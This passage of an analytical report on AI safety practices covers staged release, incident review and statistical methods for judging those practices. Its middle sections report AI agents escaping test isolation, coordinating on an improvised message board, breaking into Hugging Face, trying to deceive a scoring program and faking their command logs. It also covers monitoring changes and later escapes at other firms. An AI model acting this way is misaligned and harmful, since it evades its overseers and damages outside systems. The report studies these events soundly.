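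A four-month gap starting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April would have ended in early August, and a six-month gap in early October. The true gap may well be longer. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models, as happened with Mythos Preview. The estimate is also for general ability, so the gap in cybersecurity could be different. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

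The value of giving defenders a few months' head start depends on how they use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new ability leads to 100 serious attacks a month until software makers fix the flaws it exposes, which takes ten months. If attackers and defenders get the ability at the same time, there are 1,000 attacks. If defenders get it four months earlier and start fixing the flaws immediately, there are 600. If they do nothing with the four months, there are still 1,000 attacks, but they start four months later.

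The real defenders did start at once, but they made repairs slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic expected the flaws it had already found to include nearly 3,900 serious ones. Even if the maintainers had made all 75 patches in the 45 days since the launch, fixing 3,900 at that pace would take more than six years.

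The pace of patching was likely to improve, because most maintainers were still within the 90 days the industry usually allows before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Mozilla, which has paid staff, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. A head start therefore seems much more useful to organisations with the staff to use it.

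Restricting access also keeps the model from many defenders. About 200 organisations had been offered direct access by early June, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Nobody has measured how many attacks the head start prevented. The number of flaws found is a poor substitute, since attackers might never have discovered most of them.

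### Whether the first users resemble later ones

Staged release may miss some harms because people who volunteer to try a new product tend to be more enthusiastic and technically skilled than later users. If these volunteers recognize and dismiss a wrong answer, a trial may show no harm even though later users would believe the answer.

A stage that recruits only volunteers can miss harm that a random stage would probably reveal. Suppose that 2% of conversations are with people in a mental health crisis, that a model gives one in 2,000 of these people dangerous advice, and that it never harms anyone else. The overall rate is then one in 100,000, as in the earlier table. A random stage of 300,000 conversations would include about 6,000 with people in crisis, which gives a 95% chance of at least one case of harm. If only 0.2% of the volunteers' conversations are with people in crisis, a stage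 of the same size would include about 600, and the chance falls to 26%. Missing nine out of ten cases in the random stage would lower the chance of seeing any harm by the same amount.

Defenders of staged release can reply that a company can choose users at random instead of relying on volunteers, or sample each country, age group and type of customer in proportion to its share of the eventual users. It can also oversample the groups it worries about, as OpenAI's researchers suggested doing with risky conversations. In the example, 60,000 conversations would give the same 95% chance if 10% of them were with people in crisis.

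Including a larger share of vulnerable people in an early release works well for accidents, but it deliberately exposes them to a model the company is unsure about, and the company often doesn't know who they are. It might do better to start with less vulnerable users, fix the problems they reveal, and then admit a representative sample under close monitoring. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced plans for an "alpha" phase with users who opt in. These users may describe problems more clearly than a thumbs-down can, but their experience will be a poor guide to how often other users have the same problems.

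Representative sampling is much less useful against deliberate misuse. Anthropic chose its first partners for Mythos Preview because they were unlike the people it feared would misuse the model, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of what criminals would do. Admitting a random sample of applicants would have taught it more about misuse, but would also have given the model to some people who intended to misuse it. Even then, a patient criminal could behave well until access was general. For this kind of harm, a developer has to learn mainly from hired attackers, and use the early stages to limit who gets the model and give defenders time to prepare.

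## When incident review prevents repeats

Tests and staged releases miss some faults, which are found only when they cause harm or a near miss. To prevent a repeat, people have to notice the incident, report it to someone who can act, find its causes, make a change, check that the change worked, and tell other organisations that may have the same problem.

A failure at one step can waste good work at the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company notices 10% of its incidents and succeeds at each of the next four steps 80% of the time. It would have a working fix for about 4% of its incidents (0.1 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.04). Perfect investigations would raise this to 5%, while noticing half of the incidents would raise it to 20%. A company with good investigators may therefore gain more from better logs than from better investigations.

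A company's failure to notice most incidents matters less when the same fault causes many of them, because it may need to notice only one. Rare faults are much more likely to go unnoticed.

Different settings tend to break different steps:

| Step | What can break it | Where this is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody monitors use, or the failure looks like ordinary work | Downloaded open-weight models, small deployers without logs |
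| Report | Staff fear blame or don't know whom to tell | Companies that punish mistakes, deployers with no contact at their supplier |
| Find causes | Records are missing, or reviewers stop at the operator's mistake | Products that combine several companies' software |
| Change something | Reviewers cannot order a change, or it would delay a launch | Companies racing their competitors |
| Check the change | Everyone moves on once the immediate problem stops | Small organisations without testers, teams with deadlines |
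| Tell others | Lawyers fear lawsuits, and managers fear bad publicity or helping attackers | Companies that expect to be sued or investigated |

A developer that releases a model's weights may never hear about an incident, and it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. It can still use the incidents it does learn about to change its next model and to warn people who run the current one.

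Small deployers often fail at the first step. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant leaves an allergy out of one referral letter in 500. A doctor who spots the omission will probably correct the letter and carry on. If the clinic keeps no logs, nobody can find the other faulty letters. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that failures that look plausible are especially dangerous because people check less after getting many good answers. They want every action by an agent to leave a record of the evidence it used and the rule that permitted it. They base their argument on other people's research and did not measure how common these failures are.

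### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI later published a detailed chronology:

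| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file. Agents come to use such notes as a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team sees both the unauthorised access and the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
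| 4–6 July | The service that the agents are misusing crashes. Staff discover that someone has gained administrator-level control of it, rebuild it and block the route they have found |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It connects the activity to the attack and discloses its involvement |

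People at OpenAI had noticed the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack, so the company's main failure before July was in passing the information on. The leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not realise that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

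The decision on 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked then. Staff were running a test of hacking ability, and an alert about suspicious activity could easily have seemed like part of the test.

The July repair shows how a competent review can still fail. Within about two days, staff found a cause, fixed it and told the software's maker. But they treated the problem mainly as a flaw in that software, while the agents were looking for any flaw that would help them. Agents found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

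The repair also wiped the message board, and agents soon built a new one. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while agents were using the old board. The company later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for using improvised channels to work together. Repairing the service could not remove habits the model had already learned.

Checking that the old route was closed would not have revealed any of this. It would have been more useful to let agents search for new routes under close supervision before the full test resumed. OpenAI now plans to use its own models to test its defences continually.

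### Two reviews of the same attack

On 26 August, OpenAI published its own review, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a joint one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI and the independent reviewers had very different access to the evidence.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
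| Reviewers | Staff, with outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike | Three researchers, on site for six days |
| Main period | April to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | The company's own systems and staff, and millions of records of agents' work | About 1,300 records of agents' work, over 70,000 messages and files, and discussions with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Examined how training led to the behaviour | Yes | No |
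| Examined safeguards and planned fixes | Yes | No |
| Control over what was published | OpenAI | OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information |

The outside researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Both reviews trace much of the behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 93% of those that came up on the message board.

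The reviews differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR and Redwood found that most were trying to learn how the test was scored. METR and Redwood used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% focused mainly on the scoring program, and roughly 30% on solutions or other agents' work. These figures are rough because the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully and the two motives often overlapped.

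Many of the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task. They kept looking for ways to deceive the scoring program because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Which fix would work depends on the agent's motive. Hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to study or deceive the scoring program. Rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible could help with both motives, and OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of training.

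The reviewers also disagreed about whether the agents had tampered with the evidence. METR and Redwood found at least 96 records, about 7% of their collection, in which agents had faked the results of their own commands, all in small, obvious trials. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors and scoring programs use. Both findings could be right if they concern different logs, but the outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither review settles the matter. People who investigate agents may need records that the agents cannot access.

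The outside reviewers disclosed other weaknesses in their work. Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its computing credits.

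Hugging Face also published a review. An employee who worked on it said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). This is useful evidence from the victim's side, but Hugging Face could not see from its own systems why OpenAI's staff had missed the warnings.

Outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did, but they have not checked OpenAI's account of how training led to it or whether the company's fixes will work. METR has called for independent investigations that would cover both, according to The Decoder, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

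### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded with changes to its security, monitoring, training and incident response. It now requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules about which teams must be told, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

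The 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas that day they let it run because they saw no need to stop it. This matters because, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains, letting people raise a concern does not prevent a disaster unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive. Otherwise, the same people have to win the same argument each time, usually when a delay is most inconvenient.

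OpenAI has some evidence that the changes would have helped. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied this attack closely and used hindsight to make monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour. The result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an attack that looks different, or a model like Astra that writes down less incriminating information.

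In another test, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, and their tendency to break into other systems during the hacking test could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for customers, but it does not make the hacking test safe, because that test is meant to measure what a model can do without those safeguards. OpenAI has to rely more on isolation and monitoring there, so the same incident calls for different changes in different deployments.

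Some of the changes were still plans when OpenAI announced them, so the announcement did not complete the review. For example, OpenAI was developing a way to stop evaluations across the company and had not finished its rules on which behaviour requires escalation.

### Whether the lessons travelled

A second incident at another company does not necessarily mean that the company ignored the first. To conclude that, we would have to know that the second incident happened after the lesson from the first became public, that the company had time to act on it, and that the two incidents had similar causes. The date the company disclosed its incident is not enough to establish this.

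Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests going back to April. The earliest of these incidents came before the Hugging Face attack, so Anthropic could not have prevented them by learning from it. If Anthropic had noticed and disclosed them promptly, OpenAI might have had a warning before its own agents reached the internet in May.

At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. These changes came after both its own disclosure and OpenAI's, but we can't tell from the timing which review prompted them, or whether Anthropic would have made them anyway.

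Meta's acknowledgement in August that its agents had also reached the open web is similarly ambiguous. Meta may have just repeated another company's mistake, or that mistake may have prompted it to search its old records, which would be a sign that it had learned from the other company. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the incidents may share at least one cause.

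The clearest candidate for a repeat occurred at OpenAI. On 20 September, 25 days after the company published its review, an agent in a training run evaded its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within days. It also paused other work in which its most capable models use tools, although press accounts differ on whether this incident or earlier ones prompted the pause.

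Isolation failed again less than a month after OpenAI promised to strengthen it. But the outcome seems to have been much less serious than in July, when agents had access to the internet for 11 days before an alert led to their discovery. OpenAI may have become better at responding to escapes before it got better at preventing them. One incident is not enough to be sure, and the agents in September may have been trying to do less.

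### Lessons from older disasters

Organisations often fail to act on what they already know. Kroll and colleagues examined disasters in several industries and found that people had usually recognised the danger beforehand. They describe six recurring problems: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant time pressure, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and passing responsibility to operators.

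A review can lead to a change that removes the warning without reducing the risk. Silicon Valley Bank handled the early steps of a review well. Its risk staff ran a stress test showing that rising interest rates would badly hurt the value of the bank's bonds. They then changed the risk model's assumptions, while the bank kept taking more risk than it could bear. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed it.

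Blaming an operator can have the same effect. In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver may well have been inattentive, but people are generally poor at supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention. A replacement driver would have faced the same task. A company that blames a nurse for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice risks making the same mistake.

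A common remedy is to appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which this had limited effect when the dissent was insincere or the team treated it as a formality. They think critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions.

Like other studies of disasters, theirs cannot show how often organisations with the same problems avoid an accident. Their AI examples show that the problems exist in that field, but not how much harm they cause. Still, the examples make it doubtful that publishing a lesson is enough for other organisations to learn it, since OpenAI had trouble getting a lesson from an internal team to the people in charge of incident response.

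### Confidential reporting in aviation and hospitals

American aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, funds it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though this does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA issues alerts about serious hazards, but it cannot order anyone to fix them.

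Many hospitals later set up reporting schemes, partly to imitate aviation, with disappointing results. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' reports with a review of patients' records. Staff had reported only about 14% of the cases in which care had harmed a patient. Often they had not thought they should report the harm, for example because it was a known side effect. The hospitals also made few changes in response to the reports they received.

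Several differences could explain why the idea worked less well there. A pilot reports to an outside body that has no power to punish, while a nurse usually reports to her own employer. Pilots also get protection from a penalty in return for reporting. It is easier to tell that an aircraft has strayed from its assigned altitude than that a sick patient has got worse because of a mistake.

A report is also more useful when more people face the same problem. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, so one report about a confusing instrument can help all of them, while a report about an understaffed ward may help nobody outside it. AI systems have both widespread and local faults. A fault in a hosted model can affect every company that builds on it, and the developer can fix it for all of them at once, but a fault in how one clinic connected the model to its records may exist nowhere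 else.

Nobody knows what proportion of aviation incidents pilots report, so we can't compare it with the hospitals' 14%. Flying also became safer for many reasons during the same decades, including better engines, navigation and training, so we can't tell from the fall in accidents how much the reporting scheme contributed. There is better evidence that a scheme's design affects what people report than that it reduces harm.

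AI companies could follow aviation's example and have staff send confidential reports to a body that can analyse them but cannot punish the people who send them. This would help most where staff are afraid to report, but it would not help with a clinic that keeps no logs or a model that strangers run on their own computers.

### Why better review can raise the count

The number of reported incidents depends on how many happen and what share of them people report. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in one year and staff report 20% of them. It then improves its safety and persuades staff that they won't be punished. The next year it has 60 incidents and staff report 60% of them. The number of reports rises from 20 to 36, an increase of 80%, although incidents have fallen by 40%.

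OpenAI's new monitors will probably increase the number of incidents it records, since they cover work that nobody monitored in the same way before. A regulator who punished the company for that increase would encourage it and others to look less carefully. But an increase may also mean that more is going wrong. The 874 incidents in the public database mentioned earlier can't resolve such questions either, because journalists and campaigners look harder for some failures than for others.

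One way to separate the two explanations is to look for incidents by a second method. Suppose staff report 40 incidents in a year, and auditors who search the logs independently find 60, of which 12 are also among the staff reports. Staff therefore reported 12 of the auditors' 60, or 20%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is about 40 / 0.2 = 200. In general, with a incidents from one method, b from the other and m found by both:

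total ≈ a × b / m

Repeating the calculation each year would show whether the total number of incidents is falling even while reports rise. The calculation assumes that incidents reported by staff are no more likely than others to turn up in the audit. If both methods mainly find the obvious incidents, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. Both methods will also miss quiet failures that leave no trace in the logs.

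Severe incidents are a better guide than minor ones because people are less likely to overlook them, though there may be too few to show a trend. The count also has to be adjusted for use. If a company's incidents double while its customers triple, it has fewer incidents per customer, even though more people are being harmed.

To judge incident review, we need to know how often an identified cause leads to another incident. That depends on how reviewers describe the cause. If the cause of OpenAI's crash in early July was a single software flaw, the repair may have worked. But if the cause was that agents with impossible tasks would look for any way around their restrictions, the repair failed in less than two days. Before a fix goes in, reviewers should therefore write down what kind of incident would count as a repeat.

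## How to test whether a practice's effect depends on context

A test of interaction fit checks whether a practice reduces harm by different amounts in different contexts. Hardly anyone has run one for AI safety practices, where controlled experiments of any kind are rare. The calculation is simple, but the test needs far more data than most people would guess.

### The interaction test

Suppose a researcher follows 400 deployments for a year, 100 in each of four groups, and records how many had a serious incident. The numbers are invented.

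| | Without staged release | With staged release | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Open-weight | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

In the earlier notation, R = b + cC, the estimates are b = 0 and c = 10 percentage points. The average reduction over the two contexts is 5 points.

Luck could have produced these differences. Statisticians measure its influence with the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from the truth by chance. For the difference between the two contexts it is

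√[(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 100] ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 points. For the average reduction it is half that, about 3.8 points. Researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance, and both of these are only 1.3 times theirs. So the researcher has not established that staged release works on average, or that its effect depends on the form of access.

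Testing each context separately makes it easy to mistake chance for a real difference between contexts. Among hosted models, the reduction from staged release is 10 points with a standard error of 5, which just passes the usual significance test. Among open-weight models, there is no reduction. The gap between these results could easily be luck, but many people would conclude that staged release works for hosted models and not for open-weight ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends naming the groups in advance and testing the difference between them directly. Its 33 guidelines are for trials of how access to AI affects people, so applying them to safety practices is an extension, but the statistics are the same.

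The data also do not show that staged release is useless for open-weight models. The standard error for those models is 5.7 points, so the true effect could be a reduction or an increase of up to about 11 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a researcher needs a standard error of no more than the effect divided by 2.8. In this example, about 1,800 deployments would give that chance for both the average effect and the difference between contexts. Small changes to the example can raise the number a great deal:

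| Change to the example | Deployments needed to detect the difference between contexts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,800 |
| Stricter standard of proof (p below 0.005 instead of 0.05) | 3,000 |
| Ten deployments from each company, with a correlation of 0.1 | 3,400 |
| Difference of 5 points between contexts instead of 10 | 7,200 |
| Incidents ten times rarer | 22,000 |

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the stricter standard for new claims about AI, because early results in a young field are often wrong and people build on them. It also warns that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to test an average effect. This is because the difference between two contexts has twice the standard error of the average. In the original example, the difference was also twice as large as the average effect, so both tests needed the same sample size. In the fourth row, the difference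 and the average effect are equally large, so testing the difference takes four times the sample.

The researcher also has to choose beforehand whether to compare proportional reductions or percentage-point reductions. If staged release cuts the incident rate from 20% to 10% in one context and from 4% to 2% in another, it halves the rate in both, but the reductions are 10 and 2 percentage points. The effect therefore appears to depend on context when measured in percentage points but not when measured as a proportion. Percentage points are better for deciding where to spend money, since they reflect how many incidents the practice prevents, while proportions are better for judging whether the practice works equally well in both contexts.

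### Qualitative comparative analysis step by step

An interaction test works for one or two features of context, but Misangyi and colleagues point out that interactions among more than two are hard to interpret. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987, largely for comparing countries, which are often too few for ordinary statistics and too many to compare informally.

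The researcher first scores each case from 0 to 1 for how fully it has each condition and the outcome. A score of 0.5 means the case is neither in nor out of the category. If possible, the thresholds for these scores should come from outside the sample. Misangyi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers had to decide which chief executives had a meaningful stake in their companies. The researchers looked up how much very rich Americans typically invest in shares and used that to set a threshold in dollars, so an executive did not count as heavily invested merely by owning more than the others in the study. Similarly, a threshold for "thorough testing" could be based on how many prompts it takes to find a fault of a given frequency, rather than on what the average developer does.

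Next, the researcher draws up a truth table with a row for every possible combination of conditions. A case's score for a combination is its lowest score on any part of that combination. A developer that scores 0.9 for testing and 0.6 for having someone who can delay a release scores 0.6 for the two together.

The researcher then checks how reliably each combination goes with the outcome. With yes-or-no scores this is just a proportion. Ragin (2024) gives the example of dividing the number of cases with both strong left parties and generous welfare states by the number with strong left parties. For scores between 0 and 1, let x be a case's score for the combination and y its score for the outcome. Then:

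consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

coverage = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

Consistency measures how far cases with the combination also have the outcome, and coverage measures how much of the outcome the combination accounts for. In the following table of five invented deployments, x is the score for testing combined with the power to delay, and y is the score for being safe.

| Deployment | x | y | Smaller of the two |
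|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Consistency is 2.4 / 2.5 = 0.96, and coverage is 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75. The combination was almost always accompanied by safety, but it leaves a quarter of the safety unexplained. Deployment D, for example, was fairly safe without it. The absence of the combination also has a consistency of 0.68 with safety in the same five cases, which makes the 0.96 less impressive.

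Finally, the researcher keeps the rows whose consistency passes a threshold, commonly 0.8, and simplifies them. If two rows lead to the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition is redundant and the researcher merges the rows (Rohlfing 2015, *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis*). For example, if deployments with testing and the power to delay are safe both with and without monitoring, the researcher drops monitoring from that combination.

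### An example with eight countries

In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) used QCA to examine why some countries concentrate AI governance in central government while others spread it among local governments, companies and researchers. They compared eight countries on income, research capacity and level of ethical risk. Strong research capacity had a consistency of 0.86 and a coverage of 0.77 for decentralised governance. They did not study harm, but they published all their scores, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

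Sun and Chen acknowledge that this result is not robust. With a consistency threshold of 0.80, high income and strong research capacity were enough for decentralised governance. With a threshold of 0.85, a country also needed a high level of ethical risk. The change comes from a single row, containing Germany and Singapore, whose consistency is about 0.82. Singapore had fairly centralised governance and scored 0.52 for research capacity, so it only just counted as strong.

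Three conditions make eight combinations, and the eight countries fell into only five of them. Six yes-or-no conditions make 64 combinations, so even if twelve leading AI developers each had a different combination, 52 would have no cases. A researcher could study deployments instead of developers, but deployments by the same developer tend to share the same conditions, so they would fill few of the empty combinations. Elliot suggests in *Fuzzy Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that researchers with plenty of cases may also want to treat combinations with only one or two cases as empty.

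QCA has three ways to handle empty rows. The conservative solution uses only the combinations that occurred. The parsimonious solution assumes whatever outcomes in the empty rows give the simplest answer. The intermediate solution allows such assumptions only if they agree with what the researcher already expects each condition to do. Sun and Chen relied mainly on the intermediate solution. In AI safety, the universal and contingency views disagree partly about whether testing can make a deployment less safe, so a researcher who builds in the natural expectation that it never does can't use the result to choose between the two views.

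### Objections to the method

Braumoeller (2015) argues in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that QCA has no built-in way to tell how likely a pattern is to be due to chance. Researchers also examine many combinations at once, which makes a false discovery more likely. Braumoeller adapted a permutation test to address both problems and used it to show that even very strong results from a study of the Arab Spring protests could plausibly be due to chance.

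A permutation test shuffles the outcomes among the cases to measure how often chance alone produces a result at least as strong. There are 120 ways to assign the five safety scores above to the five deployments, and 16 of them (13%) give a consistency of at least 0.96, so even this near-perfect result is weak evidence.

Adding cases would make chance patterns less likely, but errors are harder to keep out of large data sets. This is a problem for qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which can be very sensitive to errors. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, used simulations to show that QCA often needs a lot of data to recover even a simple causal model. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, found that searching for patterns without allowing for measurement error could produce badly misleading conclusions. Data on AI safety practices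 are likely to contain many such errors, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company carried out the tests that its policy describes.

Seawright's more basic objection is that QCA relies purely on assumptions to get from association to cause. He thinks these assumptions are at least as strict as those of regression, the standard statistical method QCA was meant to improve on.

Lucas and Szatrowski went further, calling QCA a way to identify "asymmetric causal illusions", partly because it performed badly on artificial data whose true causes they knew. Olsen (2014), in *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions*, replied that people who use QCA interpret the results using their close knowledge of the cases, which is impossible with invented data. She also argued that a finding about one combination of conditions can be useful even if it does not produce a universal model. Rohlfing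 has pointed out that Lucas and Szatrowski's first simulation contained a mistake.

Rohlfing rejects the argument that simulations are useless because they don't use knowledge of real cases. If researchers knew their cases well enough to pick out every irrelevant condition, they wouldn't need a truth table. He adds that changing a threshold to see whether the result changes, as Sun and Chen did, is already a kind of simulation. This seems right, and anyone who accepts such checks should also accept tests on artificial data. But he thinks a single artificial data set can't show how the method performs in general.

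In *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*, Baumgartner considers all the earlier simulations defective and reports better ones, in which only the parsimonious solution gave correct results. He thinks researchers should stop using the other two, the conservative and intermediate solutions, to infer causes. Defenders of QCA therefore disagree about which of its solutions to trust.

For AI safety, QCA looks most useful for suggesting combinations of conditions that researchers can then test on new cases. It can also be part of a trial. *Pathways leading to success and non-success* used QCA within a randomised programme to promote physical activity, to find which conditions went with success and which with failure.

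### When a useful practice looks harmful

Interaction tests and QCA can both give badly wrong results if organisations choose their practices based on how dangerous their deployments are. Developers tend to test most where they expect trouble. Suppose that testing halves serious incidents in every deployment, and that large developers test 90% of their dangerous deployments but only 10% of the others.

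| Large developers | Tested | Incidents | Not tested | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Low danger | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 182 (18.2%) | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that testing more than doubles incidents. Comparing deployments of similar danger gives the right answer, but it requires a good measure of danger, which researchers may lack because developers often have private reasons for worrying about a particular model.

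Selection can also make context seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose small developers face the same dangers as large ones but choose what to test without regard to danger, so they test half of each kind of deployment. They would have incidents in 11% of tested deployments and 22% of the rest, which correctly shows that testing halves the incident rate. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that testing helps at small developers and does harm at large ones, and more data would only make the researcher more confident.

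The bias can also make a practice look more effective than it is, if the careful companies that adopt it also have better engineers and more patient managers. Urbach and Dimick suspected this kind of bias with the surgical checklist.

### What each design could establish

The surest way to remove this bias is to decide at random who uses the practice. When that is impossible, researchers have other options.

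| Design | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise a practice across teams or products | How much the practice reduces harm among those taking part | Companies that volunteer may be unusual |
| Remove one control at a time | Whether a control adds anything to the others | Usually safe only in a simulation |
| Introduce a practice at different times | The effect of having it earlier | Little time to observe slow harms |
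| Compare jurisdictions as laws take effect | The effect of a legal requirement | Large developers may act the same everywhere |
| Matched case studies | How a practice succeeded or failed | Cannot measure the size of the effect |

A company should not randomly skip safety tests it would otherwise have run, but it could randomly add something, such as a second round of testing or a longer first stage. If teams share what they learn, the company should randomise whole groups of teams so that the comparison teams don't benefit too, though this leaves fewer units to compare. Suppose a company assigns 40 teams, half to each condition, and the practice cuts the share of teams with a serious incident from 40% to 20%. The trial would have less than a 30% chance of detecting this. Counting each team's incidents and near misses, instead of recording only whether it had any, would give the trial more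 information.

Even a perfect trial can randomise only the practice, not the deployment context, because no developer will publish a model's parameters on the basis of random assignment. Developers of hosted and open-weight models will therefore still differ in size, customers and much else. If a practice works better for hosted models, the cause may be one of these differences rather than the form of access. Researchers can partly address this by checking whether the same gap appears among developers who are otherwise alike.

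Voroshilov's simulation of the Hong Kong firm removed some controls but did not try every combination. Four controls can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and a simulation can easily run them all. This matters because if two controls catch the same faults, removing only one makes no difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that both are useless. A simulation also avoids selection bias because the experimenter decides which controls are on, but it measures what an agent does, not what happens to real people.

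Staggered introduction suits a company that wants everyone to have a practice eventually but cannot start everywhere at once. Suppose some clinics begin reviewing incidents in March and the others in September. Between February and August, serious errors per 100,000 answers fall from 12 to 6 at the early clinics and from 10 to 8 at the late ones. From the late clinics, we can estimate that errors would have fallen by 2 anyway, perhaps because the supplier improved its model. Subtracting that from the fall of 6 at the early clinics gives an estimated effect of 4. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is easier to believe if the company chose the order at random.

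Researchers could apply the same method when the new laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. But a large developer will probably sell the same model in Texas as in Illinois, so users in other states may also get whatever protection the law provides. Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold is more promising, because they should otherwise be similar. This approach, known as regression discontinuity, needs many companies near the threshold, and there may be only a few. The laws also introduce several duties at once, so researchers could not attribute a change to any one practice. Because one of those duties is incident reporting, they would also need a measure of harm that does not depend on what companies report.

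Matched case studies are the cheapest option. A researcher might compare two clinics that have the same supplier, similar patients and similar staff, but only one of which does its own testing of the system. The researcher can use records and interviews to find out whether a test result ever changed a decision. One safe clinic that never tested the system would refute a claim that testing is necessary for safety. But if researchers choose a pair because one clinic had a disaster, the comparison will exaggerate the effect of whatever differs between the clinics, so researchers should choose pairs before they know the outcomes.

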